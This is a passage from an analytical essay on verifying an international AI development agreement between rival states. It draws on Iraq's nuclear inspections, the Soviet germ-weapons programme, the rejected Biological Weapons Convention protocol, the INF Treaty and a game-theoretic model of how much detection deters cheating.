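Hidden sites are the weak point in every design. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement, because inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. Inspectors could still monitor the declared chips, though at a higher cost.

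Checks at declared sites still reduce the harm a cheater can do. If B could secretly use all 2,000,000 of its H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about two weeks. If the agreement confines it to 50,000 hidden ones, the same run takes 19 months. A may be no better at finding the hidden site than before, but it has far longer to look.

The argument depends on how many chips stay hidden. Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, guesses that even its strict checks would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but admits that nobody knows. Owners might hide chips before the agreement began, or adapt chips made for gaming. A cluster of 10,000 would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27 operations, while one of 500,000 would need two months. The guess covers all the countries in the agreement, so one cheater would probably hold only part of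 the total. Even so, the agreement looks strong if the total is near 10,000 but weak if it is near 500,000.

Scher replies that the hidden stock of chips would shrink, because a cheater couldn't replace chips that wear out if inspectors tracked every new one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then have to find only the chips already hidden when the agreement began, and consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now.

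Scher knows of no good estimates of chip lifetimes, so it is uncertain how fast the stock would shrink. If 10 per cent of the chips failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 295,000 after five years. But better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more. At that failure rate, the cheater's capacity to build a dangerous model would decline only if the computing needed for one fell by less than 10 per cent a year.

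Baker and colleagues expect violations to keep getting easier and doubt that any agreement could maintain a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use the time an agreement gains to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but much of that research needs only a handful of chips, which inspectors are unlikely to find.

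## How an agreement can shelter a cheater or mislead its rivals

Declarations and inspections leave A better informed only if the agreement doesn't do as much damage in other ways. Critics of weak agreements think it would, for four reasons. Permitted work may hide forbidden work. A clean inspection record may give the cheater legitimacy, making a true accusation harder for its rivals to sustain. Governments may cut back their own spying or defences because they trust the checks. And honest parties may stop while the cheater continues.

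To show that an agreement was worse than none, a critic needs evidence that it changed what somebody believed or did.

| Harm | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | A took forbidden work for something the agreement allowed | B cheated at a civilian site that would have existed anyway |
| Legitimacy | A had a correct suspicion but could not persuade others, because inspectors had found nothing | Inspectors missed a programme that nobody suspected |
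| Relaxation | A moved analysts or money elsewhere, or dismissed a warning, because of the agreement | A's agencies missed a programme while still looking hard |
| One-sided restraint | A gave up work it would otherwise have done, and B gained from the difference | B broke a ban that A would have kept by itself |

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992) reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the buildings they checked covered little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne, who led one of the later inspection teams, recalls years of press speculation about secret work but no hard information.

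Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the secret work employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5 billion to $10 billion. A plant that separated uranium with giant magnets had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the Iraqi material under its inspection. The announcement covered only material that Iraq had declared. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, passed it on to Parliament on 4 December, according to Hansard (1990), the official record. A week later an MP asked for a report on how reliable the inspection had been, and Hogg refused because "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard 1990). By November 1991 he was telling MPs that Iraq had got round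 the inspections (Hansard 1991).

A minister had used a clean inspection to deflect a question about whether the inspections were any good, which is a clear example of the false assurance that critics of weak agreements warn about. Iraq also received technical help from the IAEA until UN sanctions led to its suspension in August 1990, according to the IAEA (1991). The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* argues that such help can inadvertently assist a secret weapons programme, so the treaty itself may have provided some of the cover in Iraq.

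The harder question is whether intelligence agencies would have done better without the treaty. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a 2005 report by a presidential inquiry, says they reached this judgement because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. It doesn't blame the inspectors for reassuring the analysts. Without the treaty, the inspectors would not have seen even a quarter of Tuwaitha, but foreign governments might have been more suspicious of Iraq and careful about what they sold it.

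### Iraq with intrusive inspectors, then with none

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes and submit to inspections far beyond the declared sites. The first nuclear team arrived in May and found that the Iraqis had stripped the wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, another suspected site. But the inspectors noticed that Tarmiya had needed a huge supply of electricity, which didn't fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there.

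Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' own pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets for separating uranium. The second team followed the magnets from one military camp to another. While guards argued with some of the inspectors at a gate, two others climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. More inspectors chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July Iraq declared its uranium separation programmes, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

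In this case inspections and intelligence worked much better together than either had before the war. The visit apparently prompted the Iraqis to move the magnets, which made them visible from above, and the next team used the photographs to know what to look for. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and even then its guards kept inspectors out of some sites for days. Neither China nor the United States would accept such terms, so we can infer little from the episode about what they would learn from a voluntary agreement.

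While the inspections were under way, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the Security Council had become complacent. It argued that the Council trusted the inspectors' monitoring system and had failed to declare Iraq in "material breach" despite repeated obstruction. If the danger had been growing, this would count as a relaxation of vigilance. American analysts, however, stayed suspicious. In 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret, though in 1997 they still had no firm evidence that it had begun.

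After the 2003 invasion, American investigators in the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991. UN inspectors had a harder time with germ weapons, because Iraq at first denied ever having had a programme and admitted to one only under pressure.

The nuclear inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, according to the Acronym Institute. In October 2002 American agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission called these assessments "all wrong".

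| Period | What inspectors could see | What American agencies believed about nuclear weapons | What later investigation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | Declared buildings | A bomb was unlikely before the late 1990s | Enough material for a bomb was 18 to 30 months away |
| 1991 to 1998 | Most sites, after some disputes | Iraq wanted to rebuild, but there was no firm evidence that it had started | No attempt to rebuild |
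| 1999 to October 2002 | Almost nothing | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding | No attempt to rebuild |

The inspectors' absence only partly explains the mistake of 2002. A review published by the CIA found that analysts had relied heavily on information from before late 1998. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that unclassified American assessments remained fairly reasonable until 2002, more than three years after the inspectors left. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented from the nuclear finding, judging the evidence inadequate, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*.

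Analysts had even ignored a useful result of the earlier inspections. They stressed Iraq's attempts to buy strong aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes matched the size and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. According to the WMD Commission, analysts had failed to find Iraq's real programme before 1991, and this made them inclined to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

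Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. A clean inspection record can make both true and false accusations harder to sustain, but in this case it didn't weaken the false accusation enough to prevent the invasion.

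The last phase therefore supports the comparative argument in one respect. Suspicion contributed to a war in Iraq, yet critics of weak agreements often assume that a government without one would at least stay suspicious, and that erring towards suspicion is safer. A fair estimate of what intelligence would show without an agreement has to include the programmes analysts would wrongly believe exist as well as those they would miss.

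### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its own germ weapons programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made real vaccines and medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

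In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Western governments learned the real scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

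Biopreparat is a good example of cover, but the convention didn't create the drug industry that the weapons scientists hid behind. The United States also showed one-sided restraint, with no offensive programme during these years, but President Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The country would probably have stayed out of the field anyway, so its restraint was a minor drawback of the convention.

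There were no inspections in this case, so it can't show whether inspections mislead people. If anything, it shows how well intelligence agencies do on their own against a programme that looks civilian. After Sverdlovsk they had good reasons for suspicion, but they had little idea of the programme's scale until an insider talked. There was mistrust on the Soviet side too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said after emigrating that he had believed the Americans were cheating until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

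Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*, a 2001 article defending inspections, argues that a right to demand an inspection after Sverdlovsk would have forced Moscow to break the treaty openly by refusing. She thinks the resulting attention might have slowed the Soviet build-up. That is possible, but American officials publicly accused Moscow, and the build-up continued.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

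By 2001 negotiators had spent six and a half years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. On 25 July the United States rejected it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full speech by Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator.

Mahley's main difficulty was that almost any sizeable biological laboratory or factory could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors could not visit them all. The protocol would have required countries to declare only some of them, and inspectors would have visited only a sample of those. Most visits would have been to countries unlikely to cheat, because most of the world's biotechnology was there. A cheater could hide weapons work at a site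 it did not have to declare.

He also thought more intrusive visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without giving complete information. According to USINFO (2001), a senior official said the same day that the draft "added nothing to our verification capabilities".

If the protocol added nothing and had drawbacks, rejecting it made sense even under the comparative standard. In November John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, went further and rejected the idea that a weak protocol was better than nothing. In the speech printed in USINFO's *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact* (2001), he said that the protocol would have given cheaters a "stamp of approval" and a "safe harbor" while lulling everyone else into a "false sense of security".

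Defenders of the draft protocol replied that Washington had made the wrong comparison. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared it with the convention as it stood. The convention relied on patchy voluntary reports, with no routine visits and no inspections of suspected facilities. The protocol would have made reports compulsory and allowed officials to ask about gaps in them. Without it, they argued, governments would have to rely on press reports and intelligence estimates, which tend towards the worst case and can make lawful work look sinister.

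They also thought Mahley had exaggerated the number of sites. National surveys suggested that Canada would have had to declare 30 to 50, Italy about 40 and the five Nordic countries about 50 in total. These figures don't really contradict his, because the protocol covered only the most relevant sites. A short list is practical for inspectors, but it leaves more undeclared factories for a cheater to use.

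Rosenberg disagreed with Mahley about cover. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government seeking germ weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant, it would fear a visit and move the work somewhere secret, where equipment would be harder to buy and any suspicious activity would draw attention. On this view, inspectors need only raise enough suspicion for intelligence agencies to know where to look, even if they don't find the weapons themselves.

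This is a good answer for plants on the list, but less so for plants left off it. Rosenberg blames the United States for many of those omissions. American negotiators had insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites and opposed declarations of production plants other than vaccine plants. They had also secured a ban on sampling during visits. Their complaints that the text was weak therefore look insincere, even though they were correct.

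Twelve trial visits, mostly by American allies, had all found that visits would increase confidence in compliance. But the hosts were cooperating, so the trials couldn't show what inspectors would learn from a host with something to hide.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) gave a simpler answer to Bolton's "safe harbor" argument in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. They thought cheaters were unlikely to join the protocol because joining would raise their chance of exposure. The nuclear record suggests otherwise. Baker cites a count of seven non-nuclear countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Staying out has drawbacks, so a government that expects inspectors to miss its secret sites may prefer to join.

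Bolton's speech also shows how badly relying on intelligence alone could work. He told the conference that the existence of Iraq's biological weapons programme was "beyond dispute", although inspectors had been gone for three years. The Iraq Survey Group later found no stocks of biological agents and no mobile weapons factories. Almost all the American intelligence on the supposed factories had come from one informant, code-named Curveball, who made it up.

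Nobody can say what the protocol would have revealed in Iraq or elsewhere, but Bolton didn't show that it would have made anyone less vigilant. His own government clearly saw the protocol's weaknesses, so a false sense of security would have had to develop later, or in governments that examined it less closely.

### Why AI offers more cover

Nuclear inspectors can often measure the difference between civilian and military work. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. AI inspectors have no such test for a chip, which can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next.

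Training a model can look similar to running it for users. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model produces enormous numbers of answers and software adjusts the model according to how good they are. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is also what a chatbot does for its users. Verifying an agreement that permits one and forbids the other would require examining more than the chips' general activity.

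The draft agreement on superintelligence described earlier, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let companies keep running today's models under supervision. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations, including its code, and could use only approved methods. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their top speed completes 10^22 operations in about four minutes. Inspectors there would therefore have to account for nearly all of the site's computing time to rule out an unreported run.

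Mahley's problem of too many sites applies only to some AI work. The largest training runs need large buildings, which are few enough to list and visit. Research into better methods is closer to biology, because it could be done at a great many ordinary sites. In MIRI's defence of the agreement, Scher cites early research suggesting that around two-thirds of recent innovations were developed in experiments that used less than 10^22 operations. The developers would not have had to report anything until they tried their methods at a larger scale.

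Civilian data centres will exist with or without an agreement, so an agreement isn't solely responsible for the cover they provide. But without one, A would have to assume that any large Chinese or American data centre might be training a frontier model. Under an agreement, A may stop assuming this about sites its inspectors have visited. If the inspectors can count chips but can't tell what the chips are being used for, A would be repeating Hogg's mistake.

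### The argument over AI agreements in 2026

Some objections to the biological protocol have reappeared in arguments about AI. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which calls for internal safety controls and outside audits. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, complains that nothing in the accord legally compels the signatories to act, and warns that it could become "convenient cover" for companies that want to cut unprofitable spending. Although the accord isn't between rival states, it raises a similar worry about legitimacy, that signatories may earn a reputation for restraint whether or not they change anything.

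MIRI responds to the objection that China would sign an agreement and run a secret project anyway. Scher thinks the chips that escaped inspectors would probably be too few to be a major concern. He says that governments that weren't confident of this would demand more access, under threat of sanctions and ultimately the destruction of data centres, an approach he calls "verification at gunpoint".

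The argument assumes that world leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If they all did, they would have little reason to cheat and good reason to accept inspectors. One-sided restraint is more likely when beliefs differ. Suppose A's leaders are frightened and B's think the danger is exaggerated. A would stop sincerely, while B might see a chance to catch up. A would probably be willing to threaten B, but it would first have to discover B's project and convince its allies that it was right.

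Other critics say a halt would leave honest countries "flying blind", because they would no longer know what a secret project could achieve. The longer the halt lasted, the less they could learn from their own experience. One answer is for an international authority to run a closely supervised project with about as many chips as it thinks a cheater might have. Scher is undecided about this. The project would resemble a company hiring people to test its security, but it would also mean developing the dangerous technology to find out how dangerous it had become.

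### What better drafting can change

Governments have already reduced the kind of cover that Iraq used at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that countries can choose to adopt. Baker explains that countries under the protocol must also declare the other buildings on their nuclear sites and the factories that make nuclear-related equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples elsewhere. In Iran they found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites. The protocol has had few other serious tests, since no country is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material while bound by it.

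An AI agreement could copy this by applying to every large data centre, including military ones, and to everything else on the same site. It could also allow fewer kinds of work at the largest sites, which would leave fewer innocent explanations for unusual activity. But data centres are valuable because of the computing an agreement would permit, and that computing will always provide some cover for cheating unless the chips are switched off.

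Legitimacy is easier to deal with, because it depends heavily on what inspectors say. If the IAEA had announced in November 1990 that it knew nothing about most of Tuwaitha, Hogg would have found his answer harder to give. The agency is now more careful, and doesn't report that a country has no secret nuclear facilities if it has only the older type of inspection agreement. For 2021 it also did not draw that conclusion for 60 of the 132 countries with the Additional Protocol in force, because it had not finished evaluating them.

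Inspectors can also make a true accusation more convincing. Baker suggests that other countries may distrust a claim from a national intelligence agency, which hides its methods and has its own interests, but accept the same claim from international inspectors. This works only if the inspectors have the right to follow up the agency's tip. An AI agreement should therefore give them that right. It should also state plainly that a clean report on declared sites doesn't show that the whole country is complying.

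A government's own legislature, unlike a treaty, can stop it from relaxing. It can protect the budget for watching the rival and require regular reports on what the agencies would probably miss. The IAEA itself doesn't rely on inspections alone. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares what countries report with what inspectors collect and with outside information, including news, research papers and tips from other governments. Krawec proposes a public database of similar information about AI, which researchers could start without any government's consent.

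Being able to relax somewhat is still a reason to sign, since most of A's savings in the earlier example came from dropping an unnecessary crash programme. A signatory should relax only as far as the evidence allows, which is difficult for a finance ministry to judge.

Under any agreement that limits what A does, A may hold back while B does not. A can reduce this danger by slowing in stages as evidence of B's compliance builds up, and by keeping the people and equipment it would need to start again. The danger also depends on how far ahead A is. Mahmood reports estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and says some American officials want to extend this lead to as much as two years before negotiating.

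Suppose A is nine months ahead and stops completely. If B's secret project advances at a quarter of A's former speed, B catches up after 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 months. At half A's former speed, it takes 18 months. If A's lead were two years, catching up would take eight years at the slower speed and four at the faster one. These figures assume that B can't steal A's work and that its secret project doesn't speed up as AI takes over more of the research. A would also have to keep racing to build the longer lead, and B might be less willing to sign an agreement that locked it in.

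## How much detection is enough

How much detection A needs depends on how much time it would have to respond. Since the Cold War, American officials have used a standard that takes this into account.

### Effective verification

In 1988 the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told senators that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant Soviet violation of the limits in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister (2005) reproduces the definition in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

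Nitze claimed high confidence, but "not perfect confidence", that violations would be caught, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, which adds that no treaty is 100 per cent verifiable. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* argued that the Soviet Union would be less likely to commit violations if the United States could detect and respond to them.

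Officials in the 1970s had used a similar standard, which they called adequate verification. The Reagan administration thought it too weak, because a rival that broke small rules at will could damage the United States politically even if it gained nothing militarily. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that the checks should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

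The INF Treaty's first years show that adequate detection can fall far short of catching everything. A 1993 government report listed six Soviet violations, such as leaving two missiles at a base after they should have been removed. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judges that none mattered militarily and that most came from sloppiness.

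A probable seventh violation was more serious. The Soviet Union had not declared 72 SS-23 missiles that it had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. This was a plain failure under the strict standard but a less clear one under Nitze's, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the 72 were about 4 per cent of the combined total. They were also nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s, so an official could make the violation look large or small by choosing which total to compare it with.

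What counts as significant also depends on the forces of the country being cheated. The State Department said in a 2010 report that Russian cheating on New START would have little, if any, effect on the American ability to retaliate, according to The Washington Times (2010). After General Chilton agreed with the report, Senator John McCain asked him what the point of the treaty was if cheating had no consequences. Chilton then said that cheating would have an effect and that the United States would detect significant cheating.

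McCain had noticed that the less a violation would matter, the easier it is to call a treaty effectively verifiable, but the harder it is to explain why anyone needs the limit. One answer is that a country may want the information and predictability a limit brings even if it could survive a breach. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification warns that arguments about checking often hide disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all.

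### Why "significant" is hard to define for AI

The United States could be relaxed about extra Russian warheads because its submarines at sea would survive an attack. A has no obvious equivalent to protect it from a rival with much more capable AI. It might be able to defend itself against a system slightly better than its own, but how large a gap it could withstand depends on abilities that neither side has seen yet.

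The number of chips a cheater tampers with is a poor guide to the harm. Aarne and Petrie consider chips with built-in security processors that could prove how the chips had been used. A cheater would have to tamper with many of these chips to train a forbidden model, but might need to tamper with only a few to run an existing model in forbidden ways, and only one to copy a powerful model out of a protected system.

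One proposal is for inspectors to examine a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices. If a cheater had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 10,000 it almost certainly would, but with a single device the chance is 0.1 per cent. This check would work well against a secret training programme but hardly at all against the theft of a model, though a theft could do as much damage.

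Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a significant violation. Negotiators could define a violation as significant if it would let B overtake A before A could respond, rather than fixing a number of chips.

### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection could deter

Gan builds a model on this idea. Countries A and B agree to pause work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. B starts six months behind. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but would do best if it advanced secretly while the other paused.

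| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these values from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 and control of the technology is worth 4. The countries split the 4 equally unless one breaks out. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

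Suppose B is thinking of cheating and A would catch it in time with probability q. If A catches it, A restarts its own work and B gets the value of a race, 1.0. Otherwise B gets 3.2. On average, cheating is worth

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) = 3.2 − 2.2q

Complying is worth 2.5 to B, so B has no reason to cheat if the expected payoff from cheating, 3.2 − 2.2q, is 2.5 or less. That requires q to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. This chance of detection is enough because B would gain only 0.7 by cheating undetected and would lose 1.5 if caught.

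A may not find this reassuring, because B would still succeed 68 per cent of the time if it cheated anyway. Checks can deter B from cheating without assuring A that it would be safe if B did. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B would cheat whatever the checks, and that B would otherwise comply, it should put the overall chance of a successful breakout at 6.8 per cent.

But A can't observe how much B values a breakout. If B puts it at 4.0 instead of 3.2, the chance of detection needed to deter B rises to 1.5 ÷ 3.0, or 50 per cent. A system designed for 32 per cent would then fail to deter B, and B's breakout would probably succeed.

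### The price of more assurance

A might want to limit B's chance of success to 10 per cent. Gan treats findings as arriving at random, at an average rate of m per month while one side is cheating. The chance that A finds nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). B would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so w is 12:

- To deter B, e^(−12m) must be no more than 0.68, so m must be at least 0.032.
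- To limit B's chance of success to 10 per cent, m must be at least 0.192.

The lower rate, which is enough for deterrence, means one finding every 31 months on average. Meeting the 10 per cent limit takes six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, which is 0.86 at the lower rate and 5.2 at the higher one. A joint pause is worth only 2.5 before that reduction.

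In this example, neither country would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because beyond that it would be better off racing. Spending all 1.5 yields 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating, but an attempted breakout would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Monitoring would have to become about 70 per cent cheaper for the countries to afford the 10 per cent limit.

### Why the response window shrinks

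In Gan's example, B is six months behind A but needs 12 months to catch up if A pauses. This is because B initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from A's ideas, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

The 12-month lead shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, their computing power doubles every six months. B stays just as far behind in capability while it complies, but the later it starts a secret project, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up.

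| Months into the pause | Months B needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter B | Cost to each country (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Deterrence requires m × w to be at least 0.383, since e^(−0.383) is 0.68. The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, so the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. B's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, A could still deter B with more monitoring, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

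A fixed deadline for detection therefore goes out of date. Finding a secret project ten months after it starts would be soon enough if B began cheating on the first day of the pause, but too late if B began a year in.

Gan varies the inputs to see how far the date moves:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
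| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| A needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| B has as much computing as A, but is still six months behind | Never works |

The last row is a reason not to wait for China to close its computing gap before negotiating. The table also suggests a remedy that Gan doesn't model, an agreement to stop both countries from adding chips. That would remove the cause of the shrinking window, although better algorithms could still shorten it.

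### What the example assumes and leaves out

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan chose the values of survival and control, and says no evidence guides them. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan also assumes that B would always have 12 months to answer a secret advance by A. If growing computing power shortened that time too, cooperation could end at month 12.4. Unequal stakes can have a similar effect. If A expected to win 60 per cent of the control in a race, B would have less to lose by starting one, and cooperation would end at month 2.9.

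The example also treats being overtaken as losing, even if the other side's lead is temporary. If B cheated from the first day and A stayed paused for the full 36 months, B would overtake A. But in the same model, A would then restart and still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, at month 39.6. B's breakout is a success only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because B could use it to attack A's data centres, so anyone using the model must also judge how significant such a lead would be.

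The monitoring costs in Gan's example cover money and effort, but not the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. If governments value those secrets more than the money, they will accept less monitoring than Gan calculates. But the example also doesn't let the countries renew their agreement repeatedly, and the chance to do so could give each more reason to keep it.

Gan assumes that every finding is true, but governments have made false accusations. In 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" breach of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on testing, recalls that American agencies had split three to three. The accusation relied on an estimate that didn't fully account for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. President George H. W. Bush dropped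 the accusation in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. In Gan's example, a similar mistake could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

### Adding what intelligence would find anyway

In Gan's example, countries pay for all their monitoring through the agreement, but real countries would also have their own intelligence. The arithmetic below, which is not in Gan's paper, adds that intelligence to the example.

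If each country's intelligence alone produces 0.01 findings a month, it has an 11 per cent chance of finding a secret project within 12 months. The agreement then has to supply 0.022 findings a month instead of 0.032, and the burden on each country falls from 0.86 to 0.59.

The countries would still agree to verification that produces up to 0.056 findings a month. Intelligence would raise the combined maximum to 0.066, which would cut the shortest workable window from 6.9 months to about 5.8 (0.383 ÷ 0.066). With Gan's catch-up times, cooperation would last until about month 23.5 instead of 18.9.

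Modest intelligence therefore adds nearly five months to the agreement, provided the agreement doesn't make that intelligence less effective. If B hid its work more carefully and halved the rate of intelligence findings to 0.005 a month, the agreement would have to supply 0.027.

The findings in Gan's model are also public, whereas A may have to keep some of its intelligence secret.

### After detection

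Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that expects to discourage, get round or absorb the response. Roberts (2001) recounts this argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had argued that to be deterred, a government must fear consequences that outweigh its gains.

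With Gan's numbers, the chance of detection needed to deter B rises from 32 to 64 per cent if A would act on only half of its findings. If A would act on fewer than about a third of them, even certain detection wouldn't deter B.

Iklé distinguished between two responses to cheating, restoring the situation that would have existed without a treaty and punishing the cheater. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent because a cheater that was caught would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Gan's example relies on restoration, which works there because B values the pause much more than a race. If B thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated and valued the pause at only 1.2, A would need a 91 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it.

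Punishment can make up for weaker monitoring. If sanctions or an arms build-up reduced the value of being caught from 1.0 to zero, a 22 per cent chance of detection would deter the original B. But Iklé doubted governments would keep up such measures. The injured country may not want to risk its other policies, and he thought world opinion had a short memory. To make its threat believable, the injured country must be willing to pay more for defence and accept fiercer military competition.

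With AI, fierce competition may be the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan tests a version with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. A would then rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching B. B can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then works only until month 10.4. Leaders who most want a pause may therefore be the least able to threaten convincingly to end it.

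### Russia's breach of the INF Treaty

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). The right to inspect ended in 2001, so when Russia secretly developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, American intelligence had to find it without inspectors.

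Russia used the treaty's exceptions as cover. The treaty allowed it to test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. According to ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, a statement from the office that oversees American intelligence, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also developing permitted missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it expected that work to hide the violation.

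The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests this disguise helps explain why the Obama administration hadn't published clearer proof. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
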